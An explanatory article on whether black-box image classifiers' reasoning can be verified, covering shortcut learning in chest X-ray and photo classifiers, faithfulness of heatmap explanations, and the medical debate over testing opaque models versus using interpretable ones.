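# Can a black-box image classifier's reasoning be verified without telling it where to look?

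## What would it mean to verify what an image classifier has learned?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "speedboat" or "pneumonia". Almost all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Training usually doesn't specify which parts of a picture should determine the label, and the finished network doesn't show which parts do. A classifier can therefore give right answers for a bad reason, and its users may not notice until that reason leads to wrong answers. Researchers disagree about how fully those reasons can be checked and whether they need to be.

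### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel. Many classifiers are convolutional networks, in which the first layer multiplies each small patch of the grid by a set of constants called weights, adds up the products and typically sets negative sums to zero. The results form a new grid, where large values mark simple patterns such as edges. The next layer processes that grid in the same way, and after many layers the values mark larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces one score for each class, and a short formula converts the scores into probabilities.

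Training sets the weights. Label-only training uses only images and their correct labels. The program computes probabilities for a batch of training images, and a loss function measures the error. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss is zero when *p* is 1 and very large when *p* is close to 0. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves each weight slightly that way, and repeats with the next batch.

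This procedure doesn't specify a region of the image, and the loss depends on the image only through *p*. Suppose two networks give identical probabilities on every training image, one by responding to the lungs in a chest X-ray and the other by responding to a mark in the corner. Their losses are identical, so comparing their predictions with the labels cannot distinguish them.

People call such a network a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and to functions a company keeps secret. Pedreschi (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, uses it in both senses too. Publishing a secret model lets people inspect it but does little to make a complicated model comprehensible. A typical medical classifier has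 about seven million weights, and a person could read them all without learning what the network responds to.

### Three senses of "important"

A chest X-ray with a hospital's metal token on it shows why the meaning of "important" matters. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Technicians place the token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and tokens often differ between sites.

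A radiologist would consider the token irrelevant to pneumonia, but it is important in the data because it reveals the hospital, which predicts the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues ranked the patients by hospital alone and reached an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.)

Whether the token is important to the *network* is harder to settle. The researchers trained another network to name the hospital. It recognised 99.95% of the NIH images, and heatmaps, which score each region of an image by its importance to a prediction, highlighted the token. This shows that the images contain the information, but the pneumonia network might still ignore it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, describes the same distinction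 between information that is present and information that a model uses.

The researchers came closer with a further experiment, in which they varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals and retrained the pneumonia network each time. The AUC was 0.739 when the rates were equal and 0.899 when they differed most, but the gain did not carry over to a third hospital system, in Indiana. So the network did use something that marks the hospital, though the experiment does not show whether it was the token.

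Statisticians have studied the difference between data and model in simpler settings. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats fidelity to each as a separate goal for any measure of importance, and *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) separates the mechanisms a model uses from the dependencies in the dataset. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the simple example of a dataset that records height in both centimetres and inches. Both columns predict equally well, but a model may use only one.

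Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the senses exact by defining what it would take for a feature to be *un*important:

- In the data, feature *X* tells nothing about label *Y*: the two are statistically independent. A variant asks whether *X* adds anything once all the other features are known.
- In the model, the prediction function never depends on *X*: one could write the same function without it.
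- In the causal sense, changing *X* would leave the distribution of *Y* as it was.

In the height example, the inches and centimetres columns add nothing to each other, so both are unimportant by the variant test, even though each predicts well alone and the model depends on at least one of them.

What an expert considers relevant doesn't fit any of the definitions neatly. The causal definition is the closest, but pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray, so editing out the shadow would not change whether the patient has pneumonia. A radiologist accepts the shadow as evidence because she knows how the disease produces it. That knowledge comes from medicine and may be missing from both the labelled images and the model's weights. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that such an expert would reject, and it does harm when the model uses it.

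### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a prediction is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. They write about language processing, but the point applies directly to images. If the pneumonia network responds to the token, a heatmap that highlights the token is faithful. It looks absurd, but it exposes a fault that a plausible heatmap of the lungs would hide. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that a faithful explanation need not be a correct argument for the answer.

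A panel of doctors therefore cannot certify that a heatmap is faithful by approving of it. Jacovi and Goldberg say that human judgement measures plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would do better at their task, even though every explanation misdescribed the computation.

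Agreement in predictions is not enough either. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the datasets she describes, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would be a false explanation of the first model.

Madsen and colleagues turn faithfulness into a claim that a test can refute. The tester first chooses a tolerance ξ and a set of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the input or to the model's internal state. The explanation must then meet two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires that |Δ − Δ′| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the change in the model's score after an intervention and Δ′ is the change predicted beforehand from the explanation. Validity requires that training prepared the model for inputs altered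 in this way.

In the X-ray example, with invented numbers, an explanation might attribute 0.30 of the pneumonia score to the token. If painting out the token lowers the score by 0.28 and the tolerance is 0.05, the explanation passes for that intervention on that image. But if the token was covered with a flat grey square, and no training image contained one, the square itself may have caused part of the drop. The validity condition addresses this problem, but it is difficult to apply to images because there is no obvious way to remove part of a photograph. Guide Labs has an interest in this definition, since it builds models to satisfy it and argues that explanations computed afterwards usually fail it. The definition is still useful to people who reject that argument because it makes them specify the intervention, and an explanation can pass when the token is erased but fail when it is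 moved to the other corner.

Not everyone would accept passing such a test as proof. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests which look only at outputs measure whether a model's behaviour is self-consistent, and that its internal process could still be different. The field also has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because an explanation simplifies the model, it must go wrong on some inputs, so researchers should ask how faithful it is, and where, instead of demanding a yes or no.

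### One prediction, a rule, or the absence of shortcuts

People who want to verify a classifier may want different things. A doctor with one patient wants to know whether that patient's score came from the shadow in the left lung. A hospital choosing a system cares about the general rule the network applies across patients. A regulator might ask for assurance that the network relies on no shortcuts at all.

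Explaining individual predictions correctly is not enough to establish the classifier's general rule. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish features that have no effect at one exact input (where the derivative of the score is zero), in the neighbourhood of that input, or anywhere. Under suitable smoothness conditions, irrelevance everywhere implies irrelevance nearby, which implies irrelevance at the point, but the reverse does not hold. A network might ignore the token when the pneumonia is unmistakable and rely on it in doubtful cases. Learning the rule requires repeating the interventions over a large, representative set of images, and the result is established only for images like those.

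The claim that a classifier uses no shortcuts at all is much stronger, because it covers every input and every improper feature, including those nobody has thought of. A single counterexample would refute it, but clean test results can't prove it because there are too many possible images to test. At 224 by 224 pixels, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. A mathematical proof might still cover a stated range of inputs.

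A deeper problem is that someone must suspect a particular shortcut before they can test for it. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments had different pneumonia rates and used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one manufacturer's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later went through the images by hand.

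Even when we suspect a particular shortcut, it may not be confined to one part of the image. The hospital network's last layer divided NIH images into 49 cells, and on average about 36 of them each indicated the right hospital with at least 95% certainty. This suggests that covering the token would leave many other clues to the hospital, although it does not prove that 36 separate patches contain them, because each cell draws on a wide area of the image. Traces of the scanner or of image compression can also overlap the lungs, in the same pixels that a radiologist would want the network to use. A heatmap centred on the lungs could then correctly show the region the network used without revealing that it relied on those traces. Rudin makes the general point that heatmaps show where a network responds but not what it does there. Her example is a picture of a husky whose heatmaps for "Siberian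 husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Some shortcuts would also survive a test at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube. Because chest tubes are common everywhere, the network might perform well from site to site, but it would fail the untreated patients who most need it. A tester can honestly report less than the regulator requested: the features tested, the interventions used, and the smallest reliance on a feature that the tests would have caught.

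### What counts as telling the classifier where to look

Explicit guidance is any training signal, beyond the class label, about what in the image should matter. A box is a rectangle around the relevant region, and a mask marks the region pixel by pixel. Both specify where the region is, but not which of its properties matter. Concept labels specify properties, such as fluid at the base of a lung. A concept bottleneck model predicts these concepts from the image and then predicts the class label from the concepts, so training has to reduce the error in both steps.

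Subgroup labels record a fact such as the hospital of origin, and researchers mostly use them to specify what should *not* matter to the classifier. Zech and colleagues in effect used hospital labels this way when they equalised the pneumonia rates. The AUC was then 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana, which was not a significant difference. The method works only for recorded subgroups.

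A radiologist who inspects a trained network's heatmaps is not guiding it in this sense, because her inspection does not change the weights. She still relies on the same knowledge she would use to guide it. Even when a network is trained without being told where to look, judging what it has learned requires some standard of where it should look, or at least of what it should ignore.

### Trust, and trust with a warrant

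*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) separates trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. A person trusts a model when she accepts a risk because she believes the model will keep to some "contract". The model is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping that contract. The paper insists that the contract be stated. The X-ray case shows why this matters, since a network can keep the contract "ranks patients well at these two hospitals" while breaking the contract "ignores the hospital of origin".

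Trust is warranted, on their account, only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers can measure people's trust, damage the model, and measure their trust again. If doctors trust a classifier because its interface looks polished, they will still trust it after the damage, so their trust was unwarranted from the start, even if the model happened to be good. The same is true of trust based on a tidy heatmap that would look just as tidy if the network were broken.

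Jacovi and Miller describe two ways that trust in a model can be warranted. A person may understand the model's actual reasoning and find that it matches her idea of sound reasoning, which requires a faithful explanation and some expertise of her own. Or she may rely on the model's record, in which case she is trusting the evaluation, which has to resemble the conditions of use. The pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score therefore didn't reflect how well the network performed at either hospital, where a doctor would have used it.

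## Does training on labels alone lead a classifier to the right parts of the image?

A network trained only on labels often responds to the object the label names. But it can also respond to a copyright notice, a hospital's equipment or the scenery behind an animal, and still score well on ordinary test images. What it responds to depends largely on which features predict the label in the training data and how easily a network can detect them.

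### Finding objects without boxes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that a classifier trained without a single box could still locate objects. Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), uses networks whose last convolutional layer produces a set of grids, each marking where one visual pattern appears. Let *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) be the value of grid *k* at position (*x*, *y*). For a given class, the network adds up each grid, multiplies the total by a learned weight *w*ₖ, and adds the results:

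*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ Σ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*), where the inner sum runs over all positions.

The order of addition makes no difference, so the class score *S* is also the sum of *M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) over all positions. *M* is a heatmap of how much each position adds to the score. The researchers kept the positions where *M* exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

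Zhou and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The system made five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error unless one guess had both the right class and a well-placed box. Their network, trained on labels alone, had an error rate of 37.1%. AlexNet, an older network, had an error rate of 34.2% when trained with boxes, and GoogLeNet, the design they had adapted, had one of 26.7% when trained with boxes. The 37.1% depended on a rule of thumb for choosing among several boxes, which the researchers kept because it helped on images whose true boxes they knew. Without that rule, the error rate was 42.9%.

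Researchers reported large gains over CAM with later methods, but Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that these gains mostly disappeared in a fair comparison. Earlier researchers had tuned their methods with different amounts of box data, sometimes from the test set. Choe and colleagues tuned CAM and five successors on the same small set of boxed images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the results. Averaged over three network designs, CAM found the object in 62.4% of ImageNet images, and the successors scored between 61.2% and 62.6%. A network trained on the ten boxed images per class did better than all of them. Choe and colleagues also prove that labels alone are not enough to locate the object when, for example, water predicts "duck" better than a duck's feet do.

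Scores on ImageNet have moved little since. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), which uses a slightly different measure, reports 64.1% for CAM and 66.8% for the newer TS-CAM. The gap was much larger on a collection of bird photographs, where TS-CAM scored 90.2% and CAM 70.4%. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) still builds on CAM, and its modification raises box accuracy by 0.03 percentage points on one standard network.

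These figures imperfectly measure whether a classifier uses the right parts of the image. Zhou and colleagues' heatmaps for "hen" centre on the bird's head, which is good evidence for a hen but may produce too small a box. A box can also be well placed when the classifier relies partly on the wrong parts, because the method discards everything outside the largest bright region. The results do show that training on labels often leads a network to use the object, since a network that didn't could hardly place so many boxes correctly.

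A second result is evidence against label-only training, though people sometimes cite it in favour. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, a method for training vision transformers without any labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, using numbers called attention weights to set how much each patch contributes. In DINO, two copies of a transformer receive different crops of the same photograph, and training adjusts one copy until its output matches the other's. The researchers then took the patches that held 60% of the attention in the last layer and compared them with outlines of the objects. They scored the overlap as the area common to both, as a percentage of the area covered by either.

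The DINO network scored 45.9, a transformer of the same design trained on labels scored 27.3, and one with random weights scored 22.0. Training on labels therefore brought attention only slightly closer to the objects than no training did. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found a similar gap in the later layers of transformers trained on labels and in CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. The gap was smaller in the early and middle layers, so these networks may separate objects from their surroundings partway through and then mix the two. High attention to a patch doesn't prove that the prediction depends on it, so these comparisons can't show which patches the classifier needed.

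### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known failure involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches. Both recognised horses well, but for some pictures the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this kind of tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

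The researchers then cut out the tag, which greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score, and pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the model's classification from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone, because they show the output changing with the tag. Researchers call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements.

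The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its score. However, the network had learned to use a plain blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. When they padded the images in another way, the network's output changed markedly. The researchers had missed this fault when they looked through heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

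### Hospitals, scanners and COVID-19

The same thing happens in medicine, where a mistake can do more harm than mislabeling a horse. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from two hospitals scored an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined images but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It had done no better at either training hospital taken separately, so the lower score in Indiana doesn't show that the network became worse at a new hospital. The combined score was probably inflated, because the network could raise it by telling the two hospitals apart.

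Their experiment with altered pneumonia rates gives better evidence of harm. A network trained on data in which 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia scored 0.641 on the Indiana images. A network trained with equal rates scored 0.732. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so both scores are uncertain and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

The first COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of this problem. Their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published studies took their negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A network could have done well on such data by telling children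 from adults.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical system to find out what it had learned. They combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 images from the NIH. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained a network on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because positive and negative cases came from the same region. That network also did well on Spanish images and poorly on images from other sources.

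Heatmaps highlighted the markers that show left and right, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and divided them by about 280 in the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect in both images. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive set, also raised the odds. These edits involved single images, so the effect sizes may not be typical.

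The network may also have learned genuine signs of disease. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, and when the researchers trained a separate image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs as the disease does. They concluded that such signs accounted for a minority of their models' performance. They were cautious even about the performance that carried over to Spain, because features such as a patient's sex are visible in X-rays from every hospital and could serve as shortcuts.

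Cropping images to the right organ does not reliably stop a classifier from using the wrong cues. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia on X-rays cropped to the lungs, with several other known differences removed. The networks still learned to use cues specific to the data source. One possible cause is that a hospital reserved one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, which would leave traces throughout the image.

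### Moving objects to other backgrounds

A classifier shouldn't use hospital markers to make a diagnosis, but whether it should use the background of a photograph is more debatable. Boats are usually on water, and people use such context too. The background becomes a problem when it influences the classification more than the object does.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In one version of the test, they pasted each object onto a background from another image of its own class, and in the other, onto a background from a random class. Pasting leaves visible traces in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them mainly reflects the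 information in the background.

This difference was between 6 and 14 percentage points for networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, and between 13 and 22 points for those trained only on the nine broad classes. The researchers could not explain why the second group relied more on backgrounds. Results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, show why the first version of the test is necessary. Its accuracy was 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones. Without the same-class result, the misleading background would have seemed to lower accuracy by 20 points instead of 6.

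Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50% of images correctly, where guessing would give 11%. The study's most quoted result is that researchers could make a network misclassify 87.5% of objects by searching for a background that would fool it and pasting the object onto it. This is a worst case, so it is weak evidence of how often such combinations arise by chance. Better networks generally depended less on the background. Among those trained on ImageNet, the gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate network and 7.8 for the most accurate.

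More recent models still show the effect. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the original object from 1,137 scenes, pasted objects into them, and ranked the pairings by how much the pasted object's class differed from the scene's usual one. Across 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the most distant pairings than on the closest. Objects still provided most of the information. On plain backgrounds, the models lost 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, while six representative models named the missing object from the background alone in 13.3% of cases. With about a thousand classes, guessing would succeed in roughly 0.1%.

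The steady decline depends partly on the measure of difference. Bersch and colleagues derived theirs from the weights of existing classifiers, and the curve had a different shape when they instead ranked classes by the meaning of their names. With some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, recognition became easier as the mismatch grew.

Some of one transformer's errors seemed to arise late in the computation, since many patches indicated the right object even when the final answer was wrong. Giving those patches more influence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but only on the images the researchers had used to develop the procedure. So a background error doesn't always mean that the network failed to detect the object.

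Removing all the context also gives results that are hard to interpret. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that ImageNet models gained about 10% in accuracy when crops included more of each object's surroundings. Part of this gain may come from useful context, and part from the models having been trained on whole photographs rather than tight crops.

### Traces of the camera

Copyright tags and backgrounds are visible, but images also carry traces that people can't normally see, such as those left by JPEG compression, sharpening or a particular make of camera. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied these traces in vision encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. From those numbers alone, a simple classifier could identify the compression settings and the type of camera much more often than chance.

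Such traces can predict content because people photograph different things in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In ImageNet, the association between class and compression is weak, at 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (one determines the other).

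An encoder can contain a trace without relying on it, so the researchers tested whether traces interfered with classification. They classified each test image by finding the most similar training images. In one condition, the training images of the correct class had the same compression settings as the test image. In the other, the images of all the wrong classes had them instead. An encoder unaffected by compression would do equally well in both conditions, but the tested encoders did not. The difference was bigger for those trained on the larger version of ImageNet, which has the stronger association.

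Those encoders differed in other ways too, so Stojnić and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class, recompressed the training images, and varied the share that used their class's setting. As the share rose, the networks became more accurate on test images compressed the same way and less accurate on ordinary ones. They also became better at identifying camera makes, which the researchers had not manipulated. This is good evidence that correlations in the training data cause the reliance. Weak correlations caused no noticeable drop in ordinary accuracy, which suggests the harm is limited.

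A stronger association between topic and camera settings also produced more interference when captions replaced class labels, in CLIP-style training on 6.4 million images. Randomly blurring the training images, altering their colours and turning some of them grey reduced the sensitivity considerably. DINOv2 is trained with these alterations and is among the least sensitive of the widely used encoders.

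### Why training prefers the tag

An invented example shows how ordinary training produces such behaviour. Suppose a training set contains 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, and 475 of the ill patients and 25 of the healthy ones have a tag on their X-ray. The rule "tag means ill" is right for 475 ill and 475 healthy patients, or 95% of the total. Suppose also that a true sign of the disease appears in 450 of the ill patients, and something resembling it appears in 50 of the healthy ones. The rule "sign means ill" is right for 90% of the total.

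Relying on the tag gives the network a lower loss than relying on the medical sign. If the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to the answer the tag suggests, its average cross-entropy loss is about 0.20. If it instead assigns 0.90 to the answer the sign suggests, the loss is about 0.33. The loss doesn't depend on which feature is medical and which is clerical. The tag would also give a lower loss on new test images from the same hospital, because they carry tags too.

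At a hospital that doesn't use tags, the tag rule labels every patient healthy, so it misses every case of the disease. If half the patients are ill, it is right 50% of the time, while a rule based on the sign would still be right 90% of the time.

A real network can combine the two features, which would lower the training loss further, to about 0.12 if the tag and the sign occur independently within each group. But its predictions would still follow the tag whenever the two disagreed, because the tag is the stronger evidence. At the hospital without tags, the network would give a patient with the sign a 32% probability of illness and a patient without it 0.6%. Both are below the usual 50% cut-off, so it would again classify everyone as healthy. However, it would still rank patients with the sign above those without it, and a lower cut-off would restore the 90% accuracy. A collapse in accuracy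 at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing about the disease.

The order in which a network learns the features also matters. In cross-entropy training, an image's effect on the weights is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. At the start, the network gives every patient a probability of 0.5, so the training signal for learning the sign is considerable. Once the network has learned the tag, most of its predictions are nearly right, and in this example that signal falls to about a fifth of its original strength. A large network can also memorise the 50 patients whom the tag misclassifies, which removes much of the remaining signal.

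The network will probably learn the tag first because it is easy to detect. The tag has a fixed shape and brightness and appears in roughly the same place, whereas disease in the lungs varies in all three. Networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Stojnić and colleagues offer this as the reason encoders pick up camera traces, which are simpler than the concept of a bird or a kitchen, although their experiments vary the strength of the correlation and not the simplicity of the cue. A network might therefore rely on a tag that predicts the disease slightly less well than the true sign, particularly if training stops early.

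Simplicity bias also makes it doubtful that a simpler model would avoid shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues tried two simpler models on the COVID-19 X-rays. One was AlexNet, which has far fewer layers than their original network, and the other was a basic statistical classifier applied to features from an ImageNet network. Both lost as much performance at new hospitals as the original had.

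## Is good test performance enough to trust a classifier whose reasoning is hidden?

Ordinary tests can miss faults like reliance on the copyright tag, and researchers disagree about how to respond. Some conclude that opaque classifiers need harder tests, while others conclude that important decisions need models whose reasoning people can follow. Most of this dispute concerns medicine, where a wrong answer can kill and doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain.

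### The case for relying on tests

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical software by pointing out that doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies a patient's mood. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) sets out and criticises London's argument. London argues that medicine knows too little about the causes of disease for its explanations to be a safe guide. For example, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because of a plausible theory of how cancer returns, until trials showed that the theory was false. Understanding a neural network would not reveal the causes either, because the associations it learns need not reflect them. London concludes that hospitals should judge classifiers as they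 judge drugs, preferably with randomised trials that measure what happens to patients. If a hospital rejects the more accurate classifier because nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed.

Grote accepts part of this but thinks the comparison with drugs fails. Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice if the trial included every relevant kind of patient, but a classifier's performance can drop at another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting there. Staff could at least see that failure, whereas a classifier that relies on a shortcut may return a wrong answer with high confidence. Grote also objects that London's approach gives doctors little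 basis for deciding when to overrule the classifier.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because the operator has to understand it well enough to control the ways it can fail. They also call testing versus explaining a false choice, since a hospital can demand both. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. This is a good answer unless the interpretable model is less accurate, in which case the hospital does have to choose and London's argument still applies.

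Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque systems on different grounds. A doctor who relies on a heatmap needs a reason to believe the program that drew it. If that program is also too complicated to follow, she has only exchanged one opaque system for another. They propose that she may instead believe a system's results when a reliable process produced them, a view they call computational reliabilism. They take over four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

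- Verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- The judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma's argument about heatmaps proves less than it seems to. A CAM heatmap is a weighted sum that anyone with the network's internal values can recompute. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested what a heatmap indicated by cutting the copyright tag out of a photograph, and they didn't have to understand the whole classifier to do it. So testing can justify trust in an explanation, just as it can in a classifier. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly, because no second program is needed to explain it. Durán and Jongsma are less opposed to transparency than their conclusion suggests.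 They recommend it as a further sign of reliability and at one point call it necessary, although their abstract presents reliabilism as a view that doesn't require it.

Grote mainly objects that the four signs are too vague to use. Nobody has specified how accurate or robust a medical classifier must be to count as reliable. The formal definition only compares a reliable system with an unreliable one, so a system slightly better than a poor predecessor might qualify.

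Durán and Jongsma stress that even a trustworthy prediction doesn't settle what a doctor should do. They imagine a system that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first and could defend their choice with the same data.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue more narrowly that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and they prefer rigorous validation across diverse populations. As Cinà and colleagues describe this position, explanations can help people study a system's general behaviour, but a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and has to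 rely on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that a doctor can judge an explanation that names a meaningful quantity, such as the patient's glucose level. But they largely concede the point for images, because a heatmap doesn't show what in the highlighted area the network responded to.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but concludes that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, and therefore, in her view, can't trust the model. That last inference applies only to people who trust a model because of its explanations. Someone who trusts it because of a clinical trial, as London recommends, has no reason to stop trusting it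 when the explanations turn out to be faulty.

Rudin's claim that interpretable models often lose no accuracy matters more, because if it is true, hospitals and courts don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, which requires more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences is equally accurate. The short model is also easier to use correctly because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

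Rudin adds that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset misses the main benefit of interpretability. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again.

Neither example involves images. A rule about age is readable because age means something by itself, while the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks have major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She claims only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible in clinical medicine but thinks that deep networks with interpretable components are promising. The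 evidence from courts and power grids doesn't show whether such a network would be less accurate on images, which has to be measured for each design and task.

Research on predicting deaths from pneumonia, which London also discusses, shows what a readable model can add. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was right about who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care.

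He is right that the network predicted something different from what a hospital might want to know. But an ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test data would have received intensive care too. A trial that used the network's predictions to decide who got intensive care could reveal it, but would do so by harming patients. A doctor could see the problem in the readable model before treating anyone.

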